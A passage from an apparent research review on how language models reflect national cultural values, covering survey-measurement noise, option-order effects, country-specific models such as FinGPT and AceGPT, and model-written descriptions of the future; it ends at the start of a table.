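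The ratio therefore indicates how well the questions separate one model from another. To judge whether a model is closer to Danes or to Jordanians, a reader needs to compare the noise with the spread between countries, which is much larger on a question like the one about homosexuality.

Nguyen and Ahmad also acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise gives a deliberately high figure. If the two are independent, the usual formula is the square root of the sum of their squares, which turns the 1.3 in the example into 0.98. Applied to their full table, it would leave roughly three quarters of the 49 pairs above 1. The ratio also applies to single answers, whereas Tao and colleagues averaged most models' answers over ten wordings. If the variation between wordings is random, averaging ten of them cuts it to about a third. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that all ten wordings share, such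 as the effect of a friendly tone.

### Models that don't answer

Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model tuned for Arabic, gave none about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place either model on the map because that requires answers to all ten questions. They argue that safety training makes models refuse exactly the questions that best separate countries, so researchers can't treat the missing answers as random.

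This explanation fits Llama better than AceGPT. AceGPT also gave a usable answer about happiness, which is hardly a sensitive subject, under only 6 of the 30 wordings, so it may have had trouble following the required format. The national pride question was also odd, because it asked "How proud are you to be your nationality?" without naming a nationality. Even so, AceGPT answered it in 5 of the 10 runs that sampled its output at random. The tests of the 30 wordings used its most probable output instead, which explains part of the apparently firm refusal.

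Nguyen and Ahmad nevertheless argue that if training text explained the Western lean, AceGPT, which was trained on Arabic, should have moved towards Arab countries. They filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the middle of the scale, which put it nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They call this placement an illustration, but it can't support their argument even as one, because it depends partly on an invented answer, and AceGPT's answers on abortion produced the 5.56 ratio, the worst in the study.

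All the questions were also in English, and an English prompt is a clue that the respondent speaks English. This weakens the similar argument about the Chinese Qwen models, which all fell on the self-expression side. Asking AceGPT in Arabic and Qwen in Chinese would be a fairer test of whether training text matters.

### The format of the answers

Nguyen and Ahmad did not vary the order of the answer options, although other studies have found that order affects answers more than wording does. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions with survey results from 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's full text instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than that.

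Similar changes appeared in a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, for example individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated their preference between the applicants. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the preference on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, though people in those roles might reasonably judge a letter differently.

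Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared how consistently models answer opinion and factual questions when the prompt varies. They measured consistency as the share of a question's variants on which a model gives its most common answer. This averaged 0.787 for opinion questions and 0.849 for factual ones. Opinion answers stayed fairly consistent when the instruction was paraphrased (0.888), but much less so when the options were reordered (0.328).

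The figures for option order may be too low. The score for factual questions was only 0.485, but a model that knows most of the answers should choose the same ones in any order. Comparing the letters a model chose, instead of the options those letters stood for, would produce such a low score. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted substituted labels back to the original letters, but not whether they did the same for shuffled options. The result for paraphrases doesn't have this problem.

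The method of choosing the model's answer can matter just as much. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared always taking the most probable next token with drawing tokens at random. When Mistral explained its answers before giving them, its average squared difference from American survey answers was 0.188 with the most probable tokens and 0.022 with random draws. Germany and Iran, the most different pair of countries in the study, were 0.069 apart. Depending on the method, the same model could therefore appear unlike every country or as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another.

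A model can match a population's average answers without matching the correlations between them. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between answers to all pairs of questions and measured how far the model's pattern was from the human one. For the Mistral setting that closely matched American averages, this distance was 1.62, while no two human populations were more than 0.95 apart. This also matters for the cultural map, whose weights come from people's answers. Part of the difference in correlations may come from asking the whole questionnaire in one conversation, where each answer can influence the next.

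### From a few questions to a whole culture

A model that resembles a country on a few survey questions may not resemble it in general, though researchers often draw that conclusion. Khan and colleagues had models answer as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groupings at close to chance level. The same was true of the human data, so the weakness lies partly in the dimensions themselves. For example, a typically Danish answer about authority is poor evidence that the same model or person will give a typically Danish answer about saving money.

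Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' were from one another. With prompts optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating that country.

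The comparison is a stricter test of models than it appears. If each country's answer is an average over many people, the averages will lie close together near the middle of the scale, while a single answer must be one of four options. A French respondent could easily be further from the French average than the German average is. The improvement from 6.14 to 1.94 also suggests that part of the distance came from the prompt.

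Middling answers can make a model look more accurate than it is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries were all near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose real score is near the middle then looks well represented, even if the model has learned nothing about it. The paper therefore also measures how far each portrayal departs from the model's average for all countries.

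### Prompt language and the task at hand

Some researchers have compared models to bilingual people, who may think differently in each language. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) question the idea that a model takes on a different "cultural mind" in each language. They gave an American and a Chinese model eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, in English and Chinese, with 100 runs per combination.

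In one task, the model had to say which two of "seagull, sky, dog" belong together. East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky, while Americans tend to pair it with the dog. GPT-4o chose more East Asian pairings in Chinese than in English (a score of 8.90 compared with 7.30), as the bilingual comparison predicts. The Chinese model, ERNIE 4.5, chose fewer in Chinese than in English (5.30 compared with 6.78), and the average over both models showed no effect of language. Of the 18 measures in the paper's summary, switching languages reproduced the human pattern on 8, and switching from GPT-4o to ERNIE 4.5 reproduced it on 7.

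Hu and colleagues used only one prompt per task, so some of these contradictions may be noise from the prompt's wording. They also compared only one developer from each country. Their results are still a good reason to doubt that using a particular language makes a model adopt a complete national outlook. Language can affect answers on particular subjects, as Waight and colleagues found for questions about China's government.

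The task can also change a model's preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models did this while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. Their choices differed significantly between two of these contexts in 37% of tests. For one Llama model, changing the context also made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the setting that controls randomness, which is what chance alone would produce.

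Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video blog and richer countries more when given no task. A survey question without a task is therefore one context among several, with a formal, essay-like style. This pattern fits the mixture view of language models, since school essays and Reddit posts come from different people.

The broad order of preferences was much more stable. Trhlik and colleagues also had the models rank 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war, and the rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

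### Alternatives to direct questions

Averaging over more answers is the simplest remedy. Libovický recommends dozens of random draws and more than one measure of similarity. *Measuring the Machine* describes a procedure for testing and refining prompts before the survey. These steps reduce accidental variation, but they can't help when a model refuses to answer a question or always chooses the middle of the scale.

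Another remedy is to replace abstract questions with everyday decisions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), results from a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, while results from concrete scenarios varied by 2.5%. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the cultural map's questions into dilemmas with two options. Instead of asking how important religion is, they asked whether the model supports a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly:

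P = p(secular option) / [p(secular option) + p(traditional option)]

Asking models to choose between two options avoids two problems that occurred with direct questions. Llama's refusal rate reached 30% when the prompt described a country in detail, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. Randomly assigning the options to A and B also keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for a value.

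The formula leaves out the probability of anything else the model might have written. If a model gives 6% to the secular option, 2% to the traditional one and 92% to the opening words of a refusal, P is 0.75, the same as for a model that gives them 75% and 25%. Whether to treat a refusal as hiding a preference or as the model's real behaviour depends on what the reader wants to know. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently by nationality when it had to choose, but picked "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available. A forced choice may reveal a tendency that also affects the model's decisions elsewhere, or it may create one that has no effect outside the test.

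Dang and colleagues also checked their dilemmas on people, which few such studies do, by asking 65 Vietnamese respondents both the original questions and the matching dilemmas. For six of the ten values, the two sets of answers were related on at least one statistical test. The other four dilemmas may measure something else, such as respect for company policy. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, and they tried it only in English on three small models.

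Arora and colleagues address a different problem, which is that a test with right answers mixes up what a model knows with what it prefers. Their test, DiSCo, has no wrong answers, so only the distribution of choices matters. They rotate the options through all four positions and divide the number of times a model selects each culture by the number of times that culture appeared. This removes most of the effect of position, which Kamal and colleagues found to be large, but an even spread across 12 cultures is still an arbitrary standard.

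The design also separates a model's default from its ability to adapt. When the prompt named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the right culture's option 50–66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These prompts helped users from well-represented cultures most, and in every model they widened the gap between four such cultures and Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and Assam.

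### Which survey findings to keep

The best-supported finding is that the models lean towards self-expression values. Tao and colleagues found this in all five of their models, and Nguyen and Ahmad found it in all ten that they could place. The lean became stronger when Dang and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with dilemmas. Most of this evidence comes from English prompts, but Durmus and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues found that translating the questions barely brought answers closer to local opinion.

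Large distances on the cultural map are also reliable enough to use. GPT-4o's default answers were almost 4 units further from Jordan's than from Finland's, a larger difference than any shift Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing the tone. Its distances from Finland and the Netherlands differed by only 0.25 units, too little to show which country it resembles more. A model's exact coordinates, nearest country and rank among similar models all depend on differences this small, so they are less reliable.

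Assistants' answers also vary less than people's in several kinds of test, including those of Santurkar and colleagues and Lam and colleagues. In the most extreme case in Hu and colleagues' study, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the highest possible rating in all 100 English runs.

Differences measured by changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest fixed are more trustworthy than a model's absolute position, because some of the noise affects both versions equally. Naming a country usually brings a model's answers closer to that country's when the country's values are far from the model's default. Tao and colleagues found this, as did Wedgwood and colleagues with different questions and scores. Rystrøm and colleagues used many varied prompts, so their results for Danish and Dutch depend less on accidents of wording than most, though it is still unclear where those answers came from.

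## Models built for particular countries and languages

Some developers have released models meant for one country or language community. They chose the training text with that population in mind, and many published a description of it. If national-language web text gives a model that population's views, the effect should be easier to find in these models than in a general assistant whose training text is secret.

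### Why developers build them

In the talk *Towards Open Foundation Models for Europe* (2025), Pyysalo, who helped build FinGPT, argued that American and Chinese companies make the leading models and that smaller European languages are a secondary concern for them at best. Pyysalo said that people want AI systems to "understand" their cultures and values, and that Europeans need to be able to build their own models if they want a lasting foundation that reflects European values. Pyysalo didn't specify which values those are or how to check whether a model reflects them.

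FinGPT's developers gave more practical reasons for building it when they released it. In LUMI's *Research group created the largest Finnish language model ever* (2023), Pyysalo objected that a few multinational companies own the models that will change many industries. The team, which used the LUMI supercomputer, wanted an open model and wanted Finnish to be included.

Developers of Arabic models have made a stronger cultural case for local models. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* that adapting models to a specific cultural environment is "not just desirable but necessary". Dubai Future Foundation's *Localization of Large Language Models to Arabic Norms, Culture, and Values* describes a project with a similar aim, but refers to the "diverse cultures and norms" of Arabic-speaking countries and covers regional dialects as well as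 standard Arabic.

### From scratch or from a foreign model

FinGPT is a family of seven base models with between 186 million and 13 billion parameters. Luukkonen and colleagues trained them from scratch on Finnish text alone. Finnish has few speakers, and their collection came to only 38 billion tokens, so they went through it about eight times in training. The largest model scored lower on their tests than the one with 8 billion parameters, probably because of this repetition.

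The same team made BLUUMI by continuing to pretrain BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose 46 languages did not include Finnish. They mixed the Finnish text with some of BLOOM's original training text so that the model wouldn't lose its other languages. BLUUMI answered about 60% of the Finnish test questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the best FinGPT model.

Later Finnish projects all added other languages. Pyysalo lists Poro, trained on Finnish, English and code; Viking, which covers the Nordic languages as well as English and code; and Poro 2, which continues the training of Meta's Llama. These models produce better Finnish than FinGPT, but they were also trained on a great deal of text that Finns did not write.

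AceGPT is Llama 2 with continued pretraining on Arabic and English text. Huang and colleagues then post-trained it on questions that Arabic speakers had asked on Quora, but GPT-4, an American model, wrote the answers. GPT-4 also chose the better of two replies in 12,000 pairs. They used those choices to train the reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, so the standard for a good answer came from GPT-4. GPT-4's choices agreed well with people's in a check of 800 examples (a correlation of 0.84).

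| Model | Starting point | Text | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | None | Finnish | None |
| BLUUMI | BLOOM | Finnish and BLOOM's original text | None |
| Jais | None | Arabic (partly translated), English and code | Instructions translated from English |
| AceGPT | Llama 2 | Arabic and English | GPT-4's answers and preferences |

The description of Jais's training text comes from *ALLaM* (2024), a report on another Arabic model. Chinese developers' models, such as Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen, differ in that they are general-purpose models from large companies, and some compete for users abroad.

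### FinGPT's tests of bias and toxicity

Luukkonen and colleagues tested whether FinGPT had picked up Finnish gender patterns. They had the 13-billion-parameter model complete sentences like "The name of the plumber was", and counted a name as male or female if at least 95% of its bearers in national statistics had that gender. They compared the results with the number of men and women in each occupation in Finland.

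| Occupation | Men in the statistics | Male names from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 98.1% | 100% |
| Farmer | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Registered nurse | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Study adviser | 28.6% | 1.4% |
| Senior physician | 39.7% | 90.7% |
| Bank worker | 22.2% | 84.3% |
| Office cleaner | 17.1% | 68.2% |

They conclude that the model "broadly reflects" the real distribution. That is true of plumbers, farmers and nurses, but in 11 of the 44 occupations the model reversed the gender majority, and in ten of those it made a mostly female occupation mostly male. One of the ten may be due to wording, because the Finnish word used for "secretary" usually means the secretary-general of an organisation, but the others are harder to dismiss. Most senior physicians in Finland are women, but a model learns from the ones named in news stories and novels, some of which were written when most senior physicians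 were men.

FinGPT's gender test is one of the few that directly compare a national model with its own country, and it uses a fact about the country rather than an opinion. The result suggests that a model trained only on Finnish text can still describe Finland inaccurately.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models generate text without a prompt and ran a classifier on the results. Between 1.7% and 2.4% of the texts were classified as toxic, and the largest model had the highest rate. The rate was above 5% for earlier Finnish models, whose developer had not filtered the training text for toxicity. The researchers had used the same classifier to filter FinGPT's training text, so any abuse it fails to recognise would have passed both the filter and the test. However, they also checked a small sample by hand.

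The filter also makes FinGPT less representative of Finnish internet writing, because it removed abusive comments that Finns wrote. However, a model that produced such comments at their original rate would be a worse product.

Neither test measured opinions, and the team published no results from either for BLUUMI. Even its tests of ability needed cultural editing. The team translated most of the questions from an English collection, and had to drop about 40% of those on popular misconceptions because they were too American.

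### Arabic models and Western names

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models trained on some Arabic text, including Jais and AceGPT. They took sentences from Arabic Twitter posts that only made sense with an Arab reference, such as one about a home-cooked Arab lunch, and removed the name of the dish, person or place. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to Arab and Western names in the gap.

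The score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western name was more probable. With 50 Arab and 50 Western dishes, each sentence gives 2,500 pairs. A model whose predictions always fit the context would score close to 0%. The models scored between about 40% and 65%, about as badly as on neutral sentences.

Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western names, but a model that ignored the context and had no preference would score 50%. The results are therefore better evidence that the models failed to adapt to an Arab setting than that they strongly favoured Western things. Models trained only on Arabic also scored high, though mostly lower than multilingual models. Giving the models a few Arab examples first helped most of them, while adding the label "Arab" made little difference.

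When asked in Arabic for a story about a named character, the models used "poor" more often for characters with Arab names and "wealthy" more often for those with Western names. Many of the Arab characters were born into "a poor and modest family".

To look for a cause, Naous and colleagues trained simple models, which predict each word from the three before it, on six Arabic text collections. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia gave the most Western results, followed by those trained on international news and web pages. Those trained on local news and tweets gave the least Western results. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and some Arabic web pages are machine translations. Developers, including FinGPT's, often give Wikipedia extra weight because it is well written, and in Arabic this would add to the Western lean.

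Other research supports a link between a model's cultural output and its training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examined what OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more items it had learned to associate with a culture when that culture appeared often in the text, and for some rare cultures it produced no such items. It also named extremely common foods and clothes regardless of the culture in the prompt. An essay about a small country's future might similarly contain little that is specific to that country.

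### Words with more than one meaning

Scarce or unbalanced text doesn't fully explain cultural bias. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) made matching Arabic and English versions of the test. The models adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, whereas they should have failed in both languages if they simply knew too little about Arab culture. Food and drink remained difficult in both.

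The difference was also large when the models only had to find a name in a text. Llama 3.3 correctly extracted Arab place names from 80.7% of Arabic texts and Western ones from 95.6%. For English texts, the figures were 98.6% and 99.9%.

The models did worse on Arab names that occurred more than a million times in an Arabic web collection than on those that occurred between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. Many of the most common names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name. "Lasagna" has only one meaning in both Arabic and English. Naous and Xu found similar problems with words that also occur in Persian or Urdu, which use Arabic script, and with names that the model's vocabulary treats as a single token.

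Part of what looks like cultural bias in Arabic comes from the writing system and from tokenization, the way software divides up words, rather than from writers' beliefs. More Arabic text wouldn't necessarily correct it, and the tokenization problem gets worse with larger Arabic vocabularies. This explanation applies to names, but it can't explain why a model would advise someone to put a career before family.

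### Tests of AceGPT

Huang and colleagues asked four models 20 questions in Arabic and counted the people mentioned in the answers. Only 3 of the 25 people Jais named were Arab, compared with 22 of 56 for GPT-4 and 31 of 62 for AceGPT. The numbers are small, but Jais had the lowest share of the four models, even though it was the only one trained from scratch for Arabic.

Their main test has more than 8,000 yes-or-no questions about Arab culture and values. On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger AceGPT scored 75.0, Jais 61.4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. But its lead over AceGPT grew to more than four points on the roughly 2,500 questions that Arabic speakers had checked and corrected.

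More Arabic text did not by itself give a higher score. The 7-billion-parameter version of AceGPT was trained on 19.2 billion tokens of Arabic and scored 69.5, while the 13-billion version was trained on 6 billion and scored 75.0. The larger model's greater ability probably outweighed the difference in text. Because both models were also trained on GPT-4's answers, AceGPT's advantage over Jais can't be attributed to Arabic web pages.

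### Chinese and American models

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* compared five American and five Chinese models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model, told to play "an average person" from one of 20 countries, answered a 24-question values survey in 20 languages. The models' portrayals of countries all sat near the middle of the scale. Averaged over all ten models, the United States was the best-matched country by a wide margin. The Chinese models also matched the United States better than they matched China.

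That ranking depends on the score. By the plain difference between the models' answers and the survey results, India came first. The evaluation considered this misleading because India happens to be close to the average of all the countries, and introduced a ratio instead. The paper's prose and its formula define the ratio a little differently, but in the formula it is

ratio = country's distance from the average country / model's error for that country

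On that definition, a program that gave every country the average scores would get a ratio of 1, because its error would equal the country's distance from the average. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, so the models' error was about half of that distance. Only four other countries (Germany, Japan, India and Spain) reached 1. For the remaining 15 of the 20 countries, including China (0.87) and Bangladesh (0.59), the models' role-play was less accurate than using the average scores.

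A country's ratio was strongly correlated with the share of the web in its main language, which would fit the idea that models learn cultures from text. But the United States was far ahead of every other country on both measures, and one such outlier can produce a strong correlation even if the other 19 countries show no pattern. Role-play also tests what a model can portray, so a Chinese model could play an American well while giving typically Chinese advice when no country is mentioned.

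In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences, and reported that the models' defaults differed. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to 2 (individualist), GPT-4 scored 1.21 and ERNIE −0.89. On acceptance of hierarchy, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE 0.76. In one dilemma, an engineer had to choose between a career-defining project and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for the project, and ERNIE advised her to help the team.

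The study is weak evidence for the inherited "cultural gene" in its title. It compared only two models and asked each question once, using a setting that makes answers vary. Its description of the method does not specify which Chinese model it used ("e.g." ERNIE or Alibaba's model), and it refers to a formula for its main index but does not print it. One table and much of the literature review appear twice. Hu and colleagues, who repeated their tasks many times, found no such consistent contrast between GPT-4o and ERNIE. Even a reliable difference between GPT-4 and ERNIE would not show that the training text caused it.

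### How models describe political figures

In a larger study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to "tell me about" each of 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Asking for descriptions is closer to normal use than a survey is, but each model rated its own descriptions, so a model that reads praise as neutral would appear less favourable than it is.

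Tags such as "European Union" or "equality" recorded what each person was known for supporting or opposing. Buyl and colleagues averaged the ratings by tag and looked for the main differences. More than half of the variation was along one dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end.

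The developer's region mattered as well as the language. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while the two from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, were relatively unfavourable to them. The three Russian models were more favourable than others to people associated with Russia or the Soviet Union. Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English differed most on Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, whom the American models rated higher.

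Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, was an outlier at the progressive end when it answered in French or Spanish. Google's Gemini also leaned strongly progressive, so this position isn't distinctively European. Models from the same country could also differ widely. Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American range, and among Chinese models Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

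This is good evidence that models from different places describe the same people differently, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers argue that the text available in each language can't be the whole explanation, because models from different regions also differ when answering in the same language. They did not try to identify the causes because, they say, most developers disclose too little.

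### Why the text's effect is hard to isolate

National models differ in much more than their web text. Some were adapted from foreign models, such as Silma, which builds on Google's open model Gemma, and AceGPT, which builds on Llama 2. Both were therefore trained on a large amount of English text before their Arabic training.

Post-training adds another foreign influence. In *CIDAR*, Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues (2024) point out that most collections of example answers are in English or come from models dominated by English, and that they carry a Western bias into Arabic models. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that AceGPT's failure to resemble Arab countries is evidence against training text as the source of a model's values. Post-training weakens that argument, because training on GPT-4's answers could have hidden what AceGPT learned from Arabic pages.

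Laws also differ between countries. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require output to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese assistant's praise of the government may come from its training text, deliberate post-training, or both. In Europe, Pyysalo told LUMI that FinGPT's training data met EU requirements, and OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for more than 37 languages, has promised to comply with EU regulations.

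A clean test of the effect of national text would compare models that differ only in the text they were trained on. BLOOM and BLUUMI come close, because BLUUMI is BLOOM with additional training, mainly to add Finnish, and neither has had any post-training. Researchers could download both, ask them the same survey questions in English, which both models understand equally well, and check whether BLUUMI's answers are closer to Finnish opinion than BLOOM's. Luukkonen and colleagues compared the two only on ability. Until someone runs this test, the best evidence remains the experiment with Llama 2 and Chinese news, which did not test a released product.

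### Whether a model should match its population

Developers and researchers disagree about whether a national model that repeats its population's views is working as intended or is faulty. Huang and colleagues treat a match with Arab values as the goal, and mark a model down for departing from them. Buyl and colleagues defend national models more generally, arguing that neutrality is itself culturally defined, so a model that doesn't reflect local views reflects someone else's. In their view, having models with different outlooks may be healthy for democracy, and the greater danger is that one or a few models dominate. They think governments may want to encourage home-grown models for this reason.

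FinGPT's developers took a different position in practice. They removed abusive text that Finns had written, and gave the model's gender patterns as a reason not to use it for hiring. The model's gender pattern for nurses matches the population and its pattern for senior physicians does not, but both are a problem for an employer who wants to treat applicants fairly.

Supporters of matching also have to say which population they mean. Naous and colleagues mention that an Arabic speaker living in France might want a model to follow French customs. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, yet a yes-or-no test of Arab values has one correct answer per question for all of them. Huang and colleagues give the example of asking GPT-4 whether a woman may tell a man that she loves him. Its English answer was yes, because social norms had changed. Its Arabic answer was that Islam permits this if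 she is modest and respectful. They present the Arabic answer as suited to the local culture, but an Arab Christian who asked the same question would also get advice based on Islam.

A model that matches the national average perfectly can still serve minorities badly. Suppose 50 of a country's 1,000 adults speak a minority language and all of them want schools to teach in it, while 40% of the other 950 agree. Overall support is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. A base model that reproduced this figure would match the country exactly, but only 50 of the 430 supporters, about 12%, belong to the minority, so most of the model's arguments for teaching in the language would be those of outsiders. An assistant that always gave the most common answer would oppose such teaching, even when a member of the minority asked.

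Fenech-Borg and colleagues treat national scores as the standard but acknowledge that these averages hide the diversity within a country. Using a foreign model doesn't solve this problem, since it may contain even less information about the country's minorities. The progressive lean of Western models doesn't guarantee that they represent minorities accurately either, because a model can describe a group favourably and still misrepresent what its members think.

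A model can avoid part of the dispute by describing a norm instead of endorsing it. It can report that most people in the country oppose the schools and that most speakers of the minority language want them, and both groups could accept that as accurate. But a model can't attribute every sentence to someone, and its developers still have to decide what it does when a user asks for advice without mentioning a country. Buyl and colleagues suggest letting users adjust a model's outlook openly and requiring developers to disclose the choices that shape it.

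The right standard also depends on what the user wants from the model. Someone who asks a Finnish model for career advice has good reason to want Finnish prejudices removed, but removing them would make the model less useful for learning what Finns expect or fear.

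## What models write when asked to describe the future

Researchers who want to learn which subjects a model brings up unprompted when it writes about the future have to give it an open-ended prompt and read the responses, which takes much longer than scoring survey answers. Few have done this, and most of them used general commercial assistants and English prompts. They could describe what a finished assistant writes about the coming decades, but couldn't trace it to any one country's web text.

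### Images of the future

Futures researchers were studying descriptions of the future long before language models could write them. They call what a person or group expects the future to be like an "image of the future", a concept Fred Polak introduced in a book of that name. They collect these images from surveys, interviews, essays and films, and treat them as evidence about the people who hold them. If a Finnish pupil writes that the forests will be gone by 2050, researchers can learn about the pupil's fears from the essay even if the forests survive.

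Researchers often distinguish possible, probable and preferable futures, or roughly what could happen, what the author expects and what the author wants. Asking a model to describe a preferable future is a simple test of normative bias, since it can't answer without presenting something as desirable.

It is not obvious whose view of the future a model's description represents. Lantta (2025), in *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, suggests reading each description as the view of a fictional person, even though the description draws on the writing of large communities. On the mixture view of language models, the prompt selects that person. Someone who writes about "a probable future in 2050" in English is more likely to be a consultant or a journalist than an average citizen of any country, so an assistant's answer may resemble a trend report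 more than public opinion.

### What 108 descriptions of 2050 contained

On 22 January 2025, Lantta gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 the prompt "Describe a possible future in 2050", then the same prompt with "probable" and with "preferable". Lantta had planned to start a new conversation for every description, but the results were too similar, so after each first answer Lantta asked three times for another future of the same kind. Three conversations for each combination of model and prompt, with four descriptions in each, produced 108 descriptions. Most were bulleted lists of 200 to 800 words.

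Asking for "another" future leads a model to avoid repeating what it has just written, so the collection is more varied than the answers 108 separate users would get. This makes any remaining similarity more striking.

Lantta looked for religion and the "secular sacred", meaning things people treat as sacred outside religion, such as nature or human freedom. Lantta drew six themes from the texts and earlier research, each with a list of keywords. The table shows how many of the 36 descriptions of each kind of future contained each theme.

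| Theme | Typical content | Possible | Probable | Preferable | All 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanism | Ethical or moderate use of technology | 26 | 31 | 30 | 87 |
| Secular humanism | Purpose, human connection, personal growth | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Transhumanism | Enhanced bodies, longer lives, space colonies | 25 | 24 | 18 | 67 |
| Holistic spirituality | Mindfulness, meditation, holistic health | 14 | 11 | 23 | 48 |
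| Ecospirituality | Harmony with nature, interconnectedness | 11 | 5 | 22 | 38 |
| Traditional culture and religion | Heritage, traditions, indigenous practices | 9 | 12 | 17 | 38 |

The average description contained 3.2 themes, and only three descriptions contained none. Digital humanism appeared mostly as brief remarks about ethical AI in texts that otherwise presented technology as the solution to nearly everything, so it was less critical of technology than it sounds. Lantta found technological optimism and an emphasis on cultural diversity in almost every description, and treated them as background to the six themes instead of counting them.

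Some of the technology is hard to believe for 2050. Several descriptions included telepathy, and one future that Gemini described had a planet-wide network that let people communicate with trees. Very few descriptions included superintelligent AI, though some experts expect it well before 2050.

One person chose the themes, wrote the keyword lists and coded all the texts, so another reader might have got different counts. Lantta recommends using a team. OpenAI and Google have replaced these models several times since, and the newer ones may write differently.

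### Expected and preferred futures

Ecospirituality appeared in 5 of the 36 probable futures and 22 of the 36 preferable ones. Holistic spirituality rose from 11 to 23, while transhumanism fell from 24 to 18. Asking what would be best, rather than what would probably happen, therefore made a user more likely to read about harmony with nature and less likely to read about settlements on Mars. Ecospirituality was also less common in descriptions that contained transhumanism (25%) than in those that didn't (51%).

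In total, the themes appeared 140 times in preferable futures, 106 times in possible ones and 101 times in probable ones. Lantta reports that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure is too low, because the test treats all 347 appearances as independent when they came from only 27 conversations. The rise in ecospirituality is probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test.

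A coding rule may have widened the gap a little. Lantta did not count negative mentions, such as a probable future in which traditional cultures disappear. Gloomy scenarios were most common among the probable futures, so the rule lowered the probable counts more than the preferable ones. But there were only a few such cases.

The preferable futures contain some clear normative bias. In one of DeepSeek's, factory farming had been abolished and plant-based diets were the norm, and the description presented these changes as good for everyone. Many people would welcome them, but a cattle farmer in Argentina might not, and the prompt didn't specify whose preferences to use.

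Governments also publish preferred futures, so researchers can compare a model's output with a particular country's plans. In *Data-Driven Technology Foresight in Data-Deprived Countries*, Letaba and Fanta (2025) gave GPT-4 the role of "Foresight Strategist" and asked it to reproduce the main results of five national foresight exercises, in which experts identify technologies that may matter to their country. They ran each prompt three times and counted how many of the areas in the official reports GPT-4 also named.

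| Country | Possible | Probable | Preferred |
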